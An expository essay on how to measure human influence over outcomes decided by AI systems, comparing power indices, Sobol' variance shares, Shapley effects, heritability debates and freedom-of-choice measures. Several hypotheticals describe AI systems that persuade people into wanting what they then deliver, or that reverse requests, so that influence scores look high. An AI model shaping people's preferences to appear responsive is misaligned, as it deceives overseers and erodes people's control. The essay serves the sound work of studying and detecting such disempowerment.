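# Choosing the distribution of counterfactual preferences when measuring human influence

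## Influence as the response of outcomes to preferences

Measuring human influence means working out how much an outcome depends on what people want. The outcome can be a tax rate, the mix of goods an economy produces or the decision on one person's benefit claim. Political scientists have long studied the influence of voters, lobbies and member states, usually to find out which of them has more. AI safety researchers now study the influence of people as a whole, because AI systems are taking over work through which people have steered their economies, cultures and governments.

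Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named this concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They describe firms and public bodies replacing human labour and judgement a piece at a time, so that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. People have some of this influence explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and some implicitly, because these systems have needed people to run them. If a state no longer needs its citizens' work, it can keep holding elections while their results matter less and less.

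*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar end state, in which people are numerous and prosperous and keep formal authority but have lost effective influence. It represents human agency as a number between 0 (no meaningful agency) and 1 (strong influence "under the chosen assessment"). Most of the difficulty lies in choosing that assessment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the scenario with a critique based on mechanisms, and points out that accounts of this kind assume, openly or not, that AI progress will continue without interruption. Both those who accept the scenario and those who doubt it need a way to tell whether influence has shrunk, but they have not agreed on one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that even for military systems no formal framework yet defines the idea, and that small losses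 of control might escape notice until people have already ceded authority.

Measures of AI use, such as the share of code that AI writes or the share of decisions in which it has a part, can overstate or understate the loss of human influence. A company whose AI writes all its code may be building exactly what its owners ask for. A minister who signs every AI recommendation unread is still counted as a human decision-maker. Kulveit and colleagues list distinguishing helpful augmentation from the displacement of human influence among their research priorities.

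*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, so a great deal of use can go with little disempowerment of this kind. The paper does not treat every lost skill as lost power, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off. These findings do not bear directly on elections or markets. Privacy limits restricted the study to single transcripts, and under the paper's definition a person can see clearly, judge for herself and act on her values even if the wider world does not respond to them.

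### Influence, luck and success

The counts leave out the link between what people want and what happens. The political scientist Jack Nagel (1975), in *The descriptive analysis of power*, defined influence as a "causal relation" between what an actor would like to happen on some matter and what does happen. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, adopts this wording for lobbying, and one of his cases shows why it helps. The European Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies would react to any reform of the Common Agricultural Policy. If it writes its proposals accordingly, the lobbies have no reason to act, and a researcher who counted meetings and letters would put their influence near zero. On Nagel's definition they may have a lot of influence, because the Commission would write different proposals if farmers' preferences changed.

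Getting what one wants is different from influencing the outcome. Dür describes a common method, "preference attainment", in which researchers measure the distance between an actor's ideal outcome and the real one and treat a short distance as a sign of influence. But the distance may be short because public opinion was on the same side. A group can also have influence and still end up far from its ideal, if it prevented something worse.

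In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) set out the political theorist Brian Barry's distinction between luck and decisiveness. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying. Decisiveness is the increase in that probability if you try. An actor has more power if she is decisive against a wider range of unfavourable preferences held by others. If Mexico's interests are closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, Mexico will see more outcomes it likes. Barry would call it luckier for that reason, but not more powerful. Success, in the sense of outcomes close to one's wishes, combines luck and power.

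Averaging over many situations does not remove the mixture. *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (Napel and Widgrén, 2003) gives the example of a gang of boys whose leader proposes what to do each afternoon, subject to majority approval. One day the leader's little brother is allowed to tag along, with no say in the decision. His tastes resemble his brother's, so on average the afternoon's activity is closer to his wishes than to those of the boys who vote. An index based on average distance, which Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt proposed in 1999, would therefore rank him as more powerful than they are. A public whose wishes happen to coincide with the objective of the AI system that sets its budget is in the little brother's position. Its satisfaction could be high for decades without showing what would happen if its wishes changed.

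Lukes and Haglund object to the way this literature uses luck. Keith Dowding, who built on Barry's work, holds that capitalists are often "systematically lucky": they get what they want without acting, because of how society is structured. Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians simply by doing business, since a government's electoral prospects depend on how business behaves, and that a match between policy and capitalists' preferences that recurs year after year cannot plausibly be chance alone. Nagel's definition at least gives the two sides something to check. Business owners have influence if the policy would change when their preferences did, even if they never contact a politician, and are lucky if it would stay the same.

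Their other complaint, that powerful actors can shape what people want through the media and ideology, is harder to meet. Lukes and Haglund quote Thomas Frank on small farmers in Kansas who proudly vote themselves off their land. A test that takes preferences as given cannot detect this. An AI system that talked people into wanting something and then delivered it would look perfectly responsive. A high influence score therefore needs a separate check on where the preferences came from, which the rest of the method does not supply.

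### The shadow outcome

Napel and Widgrén quantify the causal idea by making a comparison and then taking an average. They compare the actual or predicted outcome with a "shadow outcome", the one that would have resulted if a player had acted or wanted differently. They ask whether the player could change the decision if she wanted to, and whether that change would match the shift in her preference in size and direction.

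The comparison requires an outcome function, which is a known or estimated rule that gives the outcome for each combination of human preferences and other drivers. Other drivers are everything else that affects the outcome. When an AI system makes the decision, they include the system's objective, its developer's aims and market pressure. The comparison also requires a counterfactual preference, which people do not hold but the researcher supposes they do, to see what the outcome would then be.

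Their main example has three voters who choose a policy on a scale from 0 to 1 by simple majority. Each voter has an ideal point on the scale and prefers policies closer to it. In equilibrium the outcome is the ideal point of the median voter, the one in the middle. Put two of the voters at 0.3 and 0.7 (the numbers are only for illustration) and move the remaining voter, call her Anna, along the scale:

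- With Anna anywhere below 0.3, the outcome is 0.3.
- With Anna between 0.3 and 0.7, the outcome is wherever Anna is.
- With Anna above 0.7, the outcome is 0.7.

Ex post influence is how far the outcome would change in a given situation if a preference changed. One way to measure it is the local slope, which is the change in the outcome per unit of a very small change in Anna's preference. The slope is 1 when her preference is between 0.3 and 0.7, since the outcome follows it exactly, and 0 outside that interval. So by this measure Anna has full influence when she is the median voter and none otherwise. If her preference is 0.29, the policy is 0.3, which is almost exactly what she wants, but her influence is zero, so she is lucky in Barry's sense.

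Measured influence also depends on the size of the preference change. If Anna's preference moves from 0.1 to 0.2, the outcome stays the same. If it moves from 0.1 to 0.9, the outcome rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The response ratio is then 0.4/0.8, or one half, although the local slope at 0.1 is zero. Napel and Widgrén allow for both small and large changes without calling either correct. When a policy has several dimensions, the researcher must also choose the direction of the change, such as towards economically liberal or socially conservative positions.

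Influence also depends on whose preferences change. With 99 voters instead of three, a slight shift in one voter's preference almost certainly leaves the outcome unchanged. If all 99 preferences shift by 0.1 in the same direction, with room left on the scale, the median also shifts by 0.1. The voters therefore have full influence collectively, even though each has almost none individually. Worries about AI and human influence mostly concern collective influence, which can stay high even when a few people account for nearly all of it.

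### Averaging over preferences

Ex post influence belongs to a single situation. To say how much influence Anna has in general, Napel and Widgrén average over situations:

$$\mu_i = \int D_i(\xi)\, dP(\xi)$$

Here $i$ is the player, in this case Anna. The Greek letter $\xi$ (xi) stands for one possible state of the world, which in their voting models means a full list of everyone's ideal points together with the status quo. $D_i(\xi)$ is Anna's ex post influence in that state. $P$ is a probability distribution over the states. The integral sign tells the reader to multiply the influence in each state by the state's probability and add everything up, and the total, $\mu_i$, is her ex ante influence. (They also attach a symbol for the decision procedure, because a change of voting rules changes $D_i$.)

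If the three voters' ideal points are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, each voter is the median a third of the time, so Anna's ex ante influence is one third.

$P$ covers Anna's own preference and everything else that varies. The preference distribution is the part of $P$ that places weights on her counterfactual preferences, and its support is the set of preferences that receive any weight. Suppose the other two voters are again fixed at 0.3 and 0.7, and only the weights on Anna's preference change. Equal weights over the whole scale give her an ex ante influence of 0.4, the length of the interval in which she is the median. If a researcher decides that only preferences between 0.4 and 0.6 are realistic for her, her influence is 1. If another researcher thinks she would never want more than 0.2, it is 0. All three calculations use the same voting rule, the same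 other voters and the same outcome for every preference Anna might have.

How likely Anna is to want 0.5 next year is an empirical question about her, and inspecting the voting rule can't answer it. But the three researchers may use different distributions without any of them being wrong, because it isn't clear that likely preferences are the ones to use. Napel and Widgrén argue that anyone deciding which voting weights would be fair in the EU's Council of Ministers should put countries' current preferences behind a "veil of ignorance". The classic Penrose index does this by assuming that each member votes yes or no independently, with equal probability. In their contrasting example, anyone estimating one country's influence over the next few years does better to use what is known of governments' preferences, though this can quickly go out of date, as when an election replaces a social democratic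 minister with a conservative one. Two analysts with these different purposes could study the same Council in the same week and both be right to use different distributions.

Lukes and Haglund hold that every conception of power carries a moral and political viewpoint, including those that theorists offer as purely analytic. Dowding's definition is a fair example. He defines power as the probability of getting what you want, if you act, across all possible worlds that differ from ours only in other actors' preferences. Calculating that probability requires weights on those worlds, which the definition does not supply.

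Napel and Widgrén consider measuring influence without $P$, using the total range of a player's possible impact, which is the largest gap she could open between two outcomes under any behaviour by the others. They call this measure coarse. In the 99-voter case, every voter gets the maximum score of 1, because 49 of the others could be at 0 and 49 at 1, leaving the last voter free to set the policy anywhere. With equal and independent weights, the same voter scores 1/99. The variance share, or Sobol' index, which is the fraction of the outcome's variance that is due to human preferences, also depends on the weights.

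The weights can come from four main sources. A uniform prior gives equal weight to every preference in a chosen set, as in Anna's score of 0.4 and in Napel and Widgrén's example with an agenda setter. Weights based on historical variation reflect how the preferences of the same population have differed over time, and weights based on cross-national variation reflect how preferences differ between countries. In a worst-case analysis, the researcher looks for the preference, or the distribution within a stated set, that makes measured influence smallest.

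## Why the score can change when the system does not

Anna's influence came out as 0, 0.4 or 1 partly because the policy responds to her only while she is the median voter. But the variance share, a standard tool for finding out which inputs of a model matter, can change even in a smoother system, where the outcome always responds to people by the same amount.

### Computing a variance share

Global sensitivity analysis measures how much each uncertain input of a model contributes to the variation in its output. In *Robustness of the Sobol' Indices to Distributional Uncertainty*, Hart and Gremaud (2018) divide it into three steps: choosing a probability distribution for the inputs, running the model at points sampled from that distribution, and computing statistics from the results. They note that much of the research concerns the last two steps and leaves the first to the user. When human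 influence is being measured, the model is the outcome function, the inputs are human preferences $H$ and the other drivers $A$, and choosing the preference distribution is part of the first step.

The usual statistics are Sobol' indices, which take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. The first-order index of human preferences is

$$S_H = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid H])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

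Here $Y$ is the outcome, and $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid H]$ is the average outcome for a given preference $H$ while the other drivers vary as usual. $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The index $S_H$ is the variance of these average outcomes across preferences, as a fraction of the total variance of the outcome. It is 0 if the average outcome is the same whatever people want, and 1 if their preferences alone determine the outcome.

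The total index works the other way round:

$$T_H = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid A)]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The total index for preferences is based on how much the outcome still varies with preferences when the other drivers are fixed, averaged over the values of those drivers. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of methods for valuing investments under uncertainty, explains that the first-order index measures an input's individual contribution, while the total index also includes all its interactions with other inputs.

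The first-order and total indices can differ greatly when an AI system is unreliable. Suppose a system does what people ask with probability 0.9 and the exact opposite otherwise. Then $Y = H \times A$, where $A$ is 1 when the system does what was asked and −1 when it does the opposite. Let preferences have mean 0 and variance 1. For a given preference the average outcome is $0.8H$, so the first-order index is 0.64. But for either value of $A$ the outcome varies as much as $H$ does, so the total index is 1. If the system reverses half of all requests, the first-order index falls to 0 and the total index stays at 1. People who can't tell whether a request will help or backfire have no useful influence over the outcome, so the first-order index is the better measure here.

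### One rule, three scores

Now take the plainest possible outcome function:

$$Y = bH + cA$$

The number $b$ is how far the outcome moves when people's preference moves by one unit, and $c$ is the same for $A$, a driver on the AI side such as the system's objective, which varies independently of $H$. Write $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_A$ for their standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. Since $H$ and $A$ do not interact, the first-order and total indices are equal, and the human share is

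$$S_H = \frac{b^2\sigma_H^2}{b^2\sigma_H^2 + c^2\sigma_A^2}$$

Suppose $b$, $c$ and $\sigma_A$ all equal 1. An analyst who thinks preferences vary little, with $\sigma_H = 0.2$, gets a human share of $0.04/1.04$, or about 4%. A second analyst who uses $\sigma_H = 1$ gets 50%, and a third who uses $\sigma_H = 3$ gets $9/10$, or 90%. In all three cases, people who want one more unit get one more unit. The first analyst could conclude that the AI system decides nearly everything and the third that people do, even though they agree on how the system works.

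Modellers also face this problem. *Embedding Model-form Uncertainty in Probabilistic Calibration of Digital Twins for Bridges* (2026), a paper on computer models that mirror real bridges, warns that the choice of ranges can artificially inflate the indices of some inputs. The shape of the distribution can also affect the result. A bell curve concentrates samples around the mean, which may make extreme values look less influential than they are.

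The human share can also change because of an assumption about another input. *On the consistency of Sobol indices with respect to stochastic ordering* (Cousin, Janon and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from finance, a formula for the loss that a portfolio has a one in ten chance of exceeding. The formula has two uncertain inputs, the portfolio's average growth and its volatility. When both range evenly from 0 to 1, their total indices are 0.41 and 0.64, which add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the inputs. When volatility ranges from 0 to 2 instead, the indices are 0.20 and 0.87. The index for growth falls by about half, although the range of growth and the formula are unchanged. In the same way, an analyst who considers a wider set of objectives that an AI system might have will find less human influence.

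### A rigid objective

Considering a narrower set has the opposite effect, and in the extreme case the score becomes meaningless. If the AI system's objective never varies, then $\sigma_A = 0$, the second term in the denominator disappears, and the human share becomes $b^2\sigma_H^2 / b^2\sigma_H^2$, which is 100% for any nonzero $b$.

An AI system might set a city's water price at 10 and move it by 0.001 for each unit change in residents' wishes. If those wishes have a standard deviation of 1, the price will nearly always stay between 9.998 and 10.002. Residents score 100% because all of that variation comes from them, yet they have practically no control over the price. The score is the proportion of the price's variation that comes from residents, and the system's rigid objective has removed all other variation.

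This could mislead anyone who tracks the share over time. Let $b$ be 0.1 and let $c$ and $\sigma_H$ be 1. When the system's objective varies with $\sigma_A = 1$, the human share is about 1%. If $\sigma_A$ then falls to 0.1, the share rises to 50%. A monitoring body would see human influence grow about fiftyfold, when the only change was that the AI system's objective had become more stable.

Conversely, if people's preferences never vary, their share is zero, however large $b$ is. A public that has wanted the same thing for fifty years would look powerless even if the government would have immediately followed any change of mind.

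### Slopes and response ratios

In the linear case, the other two measures don't have this problem. The local slope and the response ratio both equal $b$ everywhere and for any change in preference, however widely $H$ or $A$ varies. For the water price, both correctly give 0.001. However, they need preferences and outcomes on a common scale. If preferences are survey answers from 1 to 7 and the outcome is in euros, a slope of 0.001 could mean a large or a small influence. The variance share has no units, so it doesn't need a common scale.

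The advantage also depends on linearity. Suppose the system reacts weakly to mild preferences and strongly to extreme ones, so that $Y = H^3 + A$. The slope at a given preference is $3H^2$, which averages $3\sigma_H^2$ if preferences follow a normal distribution with mean 0. The response ratio is the difference in outcomes divided by the difference in preferences, for two preferences $H$ and $H'$ drawn independently from that distribution. Here it equals $H^2 + HH' + H'^2$, which averages $2\sigma_H^2$. The numbers below use $\sigma_A = 1$, as before.

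| Spread of preferences ($\sigma_H$) | Human share, linear system | Human share, cubic system | Average slope, cubic system | Average response ratio, cubic system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.1% | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 50% | 94% | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 90% | over 99.9% | 27 | 18 |

All three measures now depend on the distribution, and the slope and the response ratio disagree because the slope uses tiny changes and the ratio uses large ones. A ratio of 18 also doesn't mean eighteen times as much influence as a ratio of 1. A system that gives people eighteen units when they ask for one is overreacting, so it fails Napel and Widgrén's test that the change people get should match the size of the change they ask for. The measures depend even more sharply on the distribution when a system caps its response to people or responds only past a threshold.

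Interactions cause a related difficulty. In the system that sometimes reverses requests, the slope is $A$, which is 1 or −1 and averages 0.8 if one request in ten is reversed. That average depends on how often the system reverses requests, which an analyst has to estimate or assume, but not on the distribution of preferences.

In a nonlinear system, the score depends on where the preferences lie as well as how widely they are spread. Cousin and colleagues prove that widening an input's distribution raises its total index if the output responds to that input in a sufficiently regular way and the wider distribution does not sit lower on the scale. Without the condition on location, a narrower distribution can have a higher index. In their example, a steeply rising function of three inputs, the first input's total index is about 0.65 when it ranges from 0 to 1 and about 0.90 when it ranges from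 1 to 1.9, where the function is much steeper. An AI system might likewise respond more to people who want large changes than to people who want small ones. If so, a small group of similar people with strong demands could score higher than a varied group of moderates.

Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke (2017), in *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions*, show that if the output always moves the same way when an input rises, the direction of that input's average effect stays the same under every distribution they consider. An analyst who knows only that more public demand for parks never leads to fewer parks can therefore give the direction of the effect without choosing the weights. The result does not extend to the ranking of inputs, so she can't use it to determine whether people or the AI system matter more.

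### When people and the AI system move together

So far $H$ and $A$ have varied independently, but this will rarely be true of AI systems. Developers train these systems on what people say they like, and the systems in turn affect what people come to want.

If $Y = H + A$ and both standard deviations are 1, as before, but $H$ and $A$ are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the outcome is 3.6. When $H$ is one unit higher, $A$ is on average 0.8 higher, so the average outcome for a given preference is $1.8H$. Its variance is 3.24, and the first-order index of human preferences is $3.24/3.6 = 0.9$. By the same calculation, the index of the AI system's objective is also 0.9. The two indices sum to 1.8, so they cannot be shares of the variance. Each total index is only 0.1, whereas with independent inputs a total index is never smaller than the first-order index.

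The standard formula for the interaction index subtracts the two first-order indices from 1. Here that gives −0.8, a negative share of variance for an interaction that the outcome function does not contain. Hart and Gremaud warn that when inputs are dependent, some indices may be negative and can't serve as relative contributions to the variance. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), the reason is that there is no longer a unique way to split the output into a part for each input. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* notes that the most widely used estimation procedures don't work on dependent data either.

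*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) examines a substitute from game theory. An input's Shapley effect is the additional share of the variance it explains when it is added to the model, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. Shapley effects are never negative and always sum to 1. In the example above, people and the AI system each have a Shapley effect of one half.

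Shapley effects can credit people with influence they don't have. Suppose the outcome is simply $Y = A$, so that people have no say, but their wishes $H$ have a correlation of 0.8 with the AI system's objective $A$. If $H$ enters first, it explains 64% of the variance, because knowing people's wishes helps to predict the objective. If it enters second, it explains nothing more. The Shapley effect is the average, 32%, so people with no say get almost a third of the influence. Foucault, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2023) describe this flaw, which specialists call "Shapley's joke", in *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*. They compare Shapley effects with a newer index, proportional marginal effects, which gives zero to any input that does not appear in the model. After applying both to a program that estimates radiation doses from CT scans, they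 conclude that the two are different and complementary.

The total index handles the little brother correctly, since the outcome doesn't vary once $A$ is fixed. Hart and Gremaud favour it for dependent inputs because it still has a clear meaning, as the error in the best approximation of the outcome that leaves the input out. But an input can add little to a prediction and still affect the outcome. In the first example, where $Y = H + A$, a forecaster who knew the AI system's objective could ignore people's wishes with an error of only 10%, even though the outcome responds to them one for one.

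Indices of this kind cannot show where the correlation comes from. There are at least three possibilities. The developer may keep adjusting the system to public opinion, so that $A$ follows $H$. A one-unit change in what people want then moves the outcome by 1.8, partly through the AI system. Or the system may persuade people, so that $H$ follows $A$, and much of the 0.9 is the AI system's influence through changes in what people want. Or both may respond to the same news. The joint distribution, and every index computed from it, can be identical in all three cases. An analyst needs evidence about causes to distinguish them, such as what happened to the system when opinion changed for some unrelated reason.

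### How much it matters in practice

These examples use numbers that make the point easily, so they don't show how often the choice of distribution changes conclusions about real models. Paleari and Confalonieri (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis of a sensitivity analysis*, tested this on WARM, a model of rice growth. They generated many distributions for the model's parameters and ran a full Sobol' analysis for each. To keep the distributions realistic, they applied the jackknife, which recomputes statistics with some of the data left out, to parameter values from the published literature. The distributions therefore differed about as much as they would if several teams had each relied on a different selection of papers.

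The choice of distribution changed the ranking of the two most important parameters in 22% of cases, even though WARM's sensitivities normally change little between conditions. Most of the change came from parameters that had non-linear effects or interacted with others, which fits the cubic and reversing systems above.

The ranking held in 78% of cases, so a sensitivity analysis with careful distributions is still useful. But there are two reasons to expect worse results for human influence. First, the rice researchers were estimating physical quantities, so their sources should roughly agree, while sources on preferences may not. Even estimates of a physical quantity can vary widely. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a count of nineteen different distributions, in ten years of studies, for climate sensitivity, the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Second, a parameter of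 a rice plant has a true value that more data would help to find, while the right range of preferences to consider depends partly on what the measure is for. Anyone who reports a human share should at least report it under several distributions. Hart and Gremaud have a method that searches for the small change of distribution that alters the indices most.

### Lewontin's objection to heritability

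Geneticists had this argument decades earlier about heritability, the share of a trait's variance within a population that is due to genetic differences. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued from the high heritability of IQ scores that spending on schools would do little to narrow the gaps between groups. The geneticist Richard Lewontin replied in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006), an essay first published in 1974.

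Lewontin argues that an analysis of variance is "local", meaning its result depends on the genotypes and environments that happen to exist in the population. Genetic variance may be small because genes have little effect on the trait, or because everyone carries the same version of genes that have a large effect, and the analysis can't distinguish the two. Even if a trait has a heritability of 1, a simple change in the environment could alter it completely. Lewontin points out that inherited disorders of metabolism would otherwise be incurable.

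Lewontin instead wants the "norm of reaction", a table of the trait that each genotype would produce in each environment. It corresponds to the outcome function, with genotypes replacing human preferences and environments replacing the other drivers. In data on fruit flies, the genotypes' curves for larval survival at three temperatures crossed, so the best genotype at one temperature was not the best at another. With curves like these, the variance due to environments depends on which genotypes are common, and vice versa. The same dependence appears with the AI system that reverses half of all requests. If people's preferences average 0, the first-order index of the AI side is 0. If their preferences average 2, with the same spread, the index is 80%, because people now nearly always want an increase and the outcome depends mainly on whether the system reverses the request.

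When a change of environment has the same effect on every genotype (the additive case), the size of the effects carries over to other environments, but heritability does not. In the additive model $Y = bH + cA$, $b$ stayed the same while the human share ranged from 4% to 90%. Lewontin nevertheless makes an exception for the additive case, writing that the distributions are then irrelevant. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, similarly holds that under additivity heritability estimates carry over to other environments.

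Oftedal mainly aims to judge between Lewontin and the philosopher Neven Sesardic, who defends heritability on four grounds. First, Sesardic argues that a local analysis is still a causal one. Oftedal agrees, since showing that a difference in one factor makes a difference to another in a particular setting is enough for a causal claim. Second, he argues that the results can be extended to similar environments without additivity. She doubts this, because it is hard to tell which environments are similar when small differences might have large effects. Third, he argues that additivity is less rare than Lewontin supposes. She finds that he offers no evidence for this and shifts the burden of proof. Fourth, he argues that heritability has proved useful, for example in singling out possible causes of cancer for further research. She accepts this for some research but not for social policy, because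 a policy would change the background conditions.

*Heritability, causal influence and locality* (Bourrat, 2019) defends heritability more broadly. Most causal claims in biology and the social sciences hold only against some background, so anyone who rejects heritability for being local would have to reject most of them too. Bourrat also explains that the measure is easy to misread because it mixes the strength of a cause, meaning how much the effect changes per unit change in the cause, with the range over which the cause actually varies. If environments do not vary, heritability is 1 even when genetic variance is very small, as with the rigid AI objective.

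Bourrat successfully answers the objection that a variance share gives no information about causes, though Lewontin's practical warning still applies. A share computed from the last decade's preferences can correctly describe who influenced outcomes in that decade, but it can't reliably predict what would happen if people began to want something new.

Sometimes the local figure is more useful. In *When local causes are more explanatorily useful*, Bourrat imagines a gene that raises anxiety in one environment and lowers it in another. In a population split evenly between the two, the gene has no average effect, although it fully determines the trait in each environment. The same could happen with two countries if one had an AI system that always did what its citizens asked and the other had a system that always did the opposite. Pooling their data would give a first-order index of zero, even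 though citizens' requests fully determine what the system does in each country.

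## Which preferences count: actual, reasonable or all possible

Lewontin and Bourrat argued about differences that exist in some population. A researcher who measures human influence can also include preferences that nobody holds, and has to decide which ones. This choice of support comes before any choice of weights, because a system's response to a preference outside the support never affects the score.

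Economists also have to decide which preferences count in the theory of freedom of choice, which concerns how much freedom a menu of options gives the person choosing from it. A menu is a very simple outcome function that maps her preference to her favourite item, with no other drivers. Adding an option changes this function only for preferences that would lead her to pick it, so whether it adds to her freedom depends on whether those preferences count.

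### One menu, four answers

*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) surveys this literature and gives an example that can illustrate every position in it. Kamala judges Bollywood films by their dance and fight scenes. On some evenings she wants dancing and dislikes fights, and on others the reverse. A dance film is worth 5 to her on a dance evening and −5 on a fight evening, a fight film is worth −3 and 3 respectively, and a mixed film is worth 0 on both. We can add a fourth film, a damaged copy that nobody would want to watch.

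The traditional economic approach counts only her actual preference. If she prefers the dance film this evening, every menu that includes it is worth 5, and the other films add nothing. This approach is too narrow for measuring influence, because influence is a response to a change in preference and the distribution contains only one preference.

David Kreps (1979) explained why someone might still value options she doesn't expect to use: she may not yet know what she will want. Kenneth Arrow (1995) turned this into a measure of freedom. He gives each of the person's possible future preferences a probability, works out how good the best item on the menu would be under each, and takes the average:

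$$U(A) = p_1 u_1(A) + p_2 u_2(A)$$

Here $A$ is the menu, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of a dance evening and a fight evening, and $u_1(A)$ and $u_2(A)$ are the values of the best film on the menu for each kind of evening. With even odds, a menu with only the dance film scores 0, and adding the fight film raises the score to 4. If Kamala wants dancing nine evenings in ten, the dance film alone scores 4, and adding the fight film raises the score only to 4.8.

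Arrow's probabilities are hard to learn from behaviour. Doubling every value on fight evenings changes the ranking of menus in the same way as doubling the weight of fight evenings relative to dance evenings, so we can't tell from Kamala's choices between menus whether she expects many fight evenings or cares a lot about them. Some comparisons don't need the probabilities. Foster points out that the ranking of two menus holds for every choice of weights exactly when one menu is at least as good as the other under each possible preference. The dance and fight films together are at least as good as the dance and mixed films under each preference. The dance film alone doesn't meet this condition against the fight film alone, and their order reverses at even odds.

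The measure also assumes that Kamala learns her mood before she picks a film. Amartya Sen considered the case where she has to pick first. The mixed film then becomes attractive as the safe option, though she would never choose it from the full menu once she knew her mood. A government that fixes an AI system's objective for ten years puts its citizens in this position. Having many objectives to choose from at the start helps them little if they change their minds in year three.

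A wider answer includes all the preferences a reasonable person might have, not just the person's own likely moods. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed this in *Evaluating Choice* (1982), and Pattanaik and Xu worked out formal rules for it in *On Preference and Freedom* (1998). One rule counts the items on a menu that rank first under at least one reasonable preference. Under this rule, the mixed film counts on the full menu because a reasonable person might want a bit of both, even though Kamala never does. The damaged copy does not count because no reasonable person would rank it first.

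The widest answer is to include every logically possible preference, even a preference for the damaged copy. Measuring freedom then amounts to counting options. Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), derived this counting rule from three axioms, without mentioning preferences. Foster shows that Arrow's measure also ranks sets by their number of options if every ordering of the options is equally likely and an option's value is the number of options it is at least as good as. With four films, any single film then scores 2.5 on average, any two score 3.33 and any three score 3.75.

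| Menu | Actual preference (dance evening) | Arrow, even odds | Films a reasonable person might pick | All orderings equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Dance, damaged | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3.33 |
| Dance, mixed | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Dance, fight | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Dance, mixed, fight | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 |

In the last column, the damaged copy adds as much freedom as the fight film. Foster traces this to the axiom of anonymity, under which any two menus with a single item offer equal freedom. He weakens the other two axioms and finds that the only possible rankings still count options, either without limit or up to some cap. He thinks counting is defensible if we know nothing about the quality of the options, but we usually know something. Some AI safety researchers avoid equal weights by giving simpler goals more weight, though their distributions still cover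 a very wide range of goals.

### Sugden's objections

Sugden helped start the literature on reasonable preferences and later criticized it. In *The Metric of Opportunity* (1998), he describes the move from judging societies by how well they satisfy preferences to judging them by the opportunities they give people. He supports the move but gives two reasons to doubt that possible preferences can be used to measure opportunity.

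First, people may not have preferences of the required kind. Every column of the table relies on a person being able to rank the films consistently on a given evening. Sugden, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, takes seriously the possibility that the best explanations of human decisions won't involve coherent preferences. If so, a distribution over consistent rankings would be a distribution over preferences that people don't have.

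Sugden's second reason is that each person is the final judge of her own interests, and an economist who draws up a list of reasonable preferences takes over part of that role. He values opportunity because it lets each person satisfy whatever preferences she turns out to have. His own criterion ignores preferences and ranks one menu above another only if it contains everything in the other and more. It ranks the full menu above the dance film alone, but can't compare a menu of the dance and mixed films with one of the dance and fight films. In *Opportunity as a Space for Individuality* (2003) he accepts this and argues that opportunity in this sense can't be measured.

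The coherence objection is weaker against measures of influence, which don't need full rankings. A researcher can vary what people ask for, such as a vote or an instruction to an AI system, and see what happens, whether or not the request reflects a consistent ranking. The authority objection applies in full. Sugden's alternative would also not answer most questions about AI, because a new system typically makes some requests easier to fulfil and others harder, so neither set of opportunities contains the other.

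### Actual and potential difference-makers

In *Causes That Make a Difference* (2007), the philosopher of science C. Kenneth Waters draws a similar line between causes. A potential difference-maker is a cause that would change the effect if it were changed. An actual difference-maker also varies in the population being studied, and its variation accounts for differences that really occur there. In his example, bacteria need both DNA and an enzyme, RNA polymerase, to make RNA. The RNA molecules in a cell have different sequences because they are copied from different stretches of DNA, while the enzyme is the same throughout. DNA is therefore an actual difference-maker for the sequence, and the enzyme only a potential one. Likewise, the public that wants the same thing for fifty years, under a government ready to follow it, is only a potential difference-maker for policy.

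Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) put numbers on this idea in *Measuring Causal Specificity*. A cause is specific to the extent that setting it to different values gives fine control over the effect. A light switch is not very specific, since it offers only on and off, while a radio dial is much more so. They measure specificity by mutual information, which in the case of human preferences is

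$$I(Y;\hat{H}) = \mathrm{Ent}(Y) - \mathrm{Ent}(Y \mid \hat{H})$$

$\mathrm{Ent}$ stands for entropy, the uncertainty about the outcome $Y$, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The measure is how much knowing the preference reduces that uncertainty. The hat on $\hat{H}$ means that an experimenter sets the preference instead of observing it. Correlation alone therefore doesn't count, so the little brother who happens to share the gang leader's tastes scores zero.

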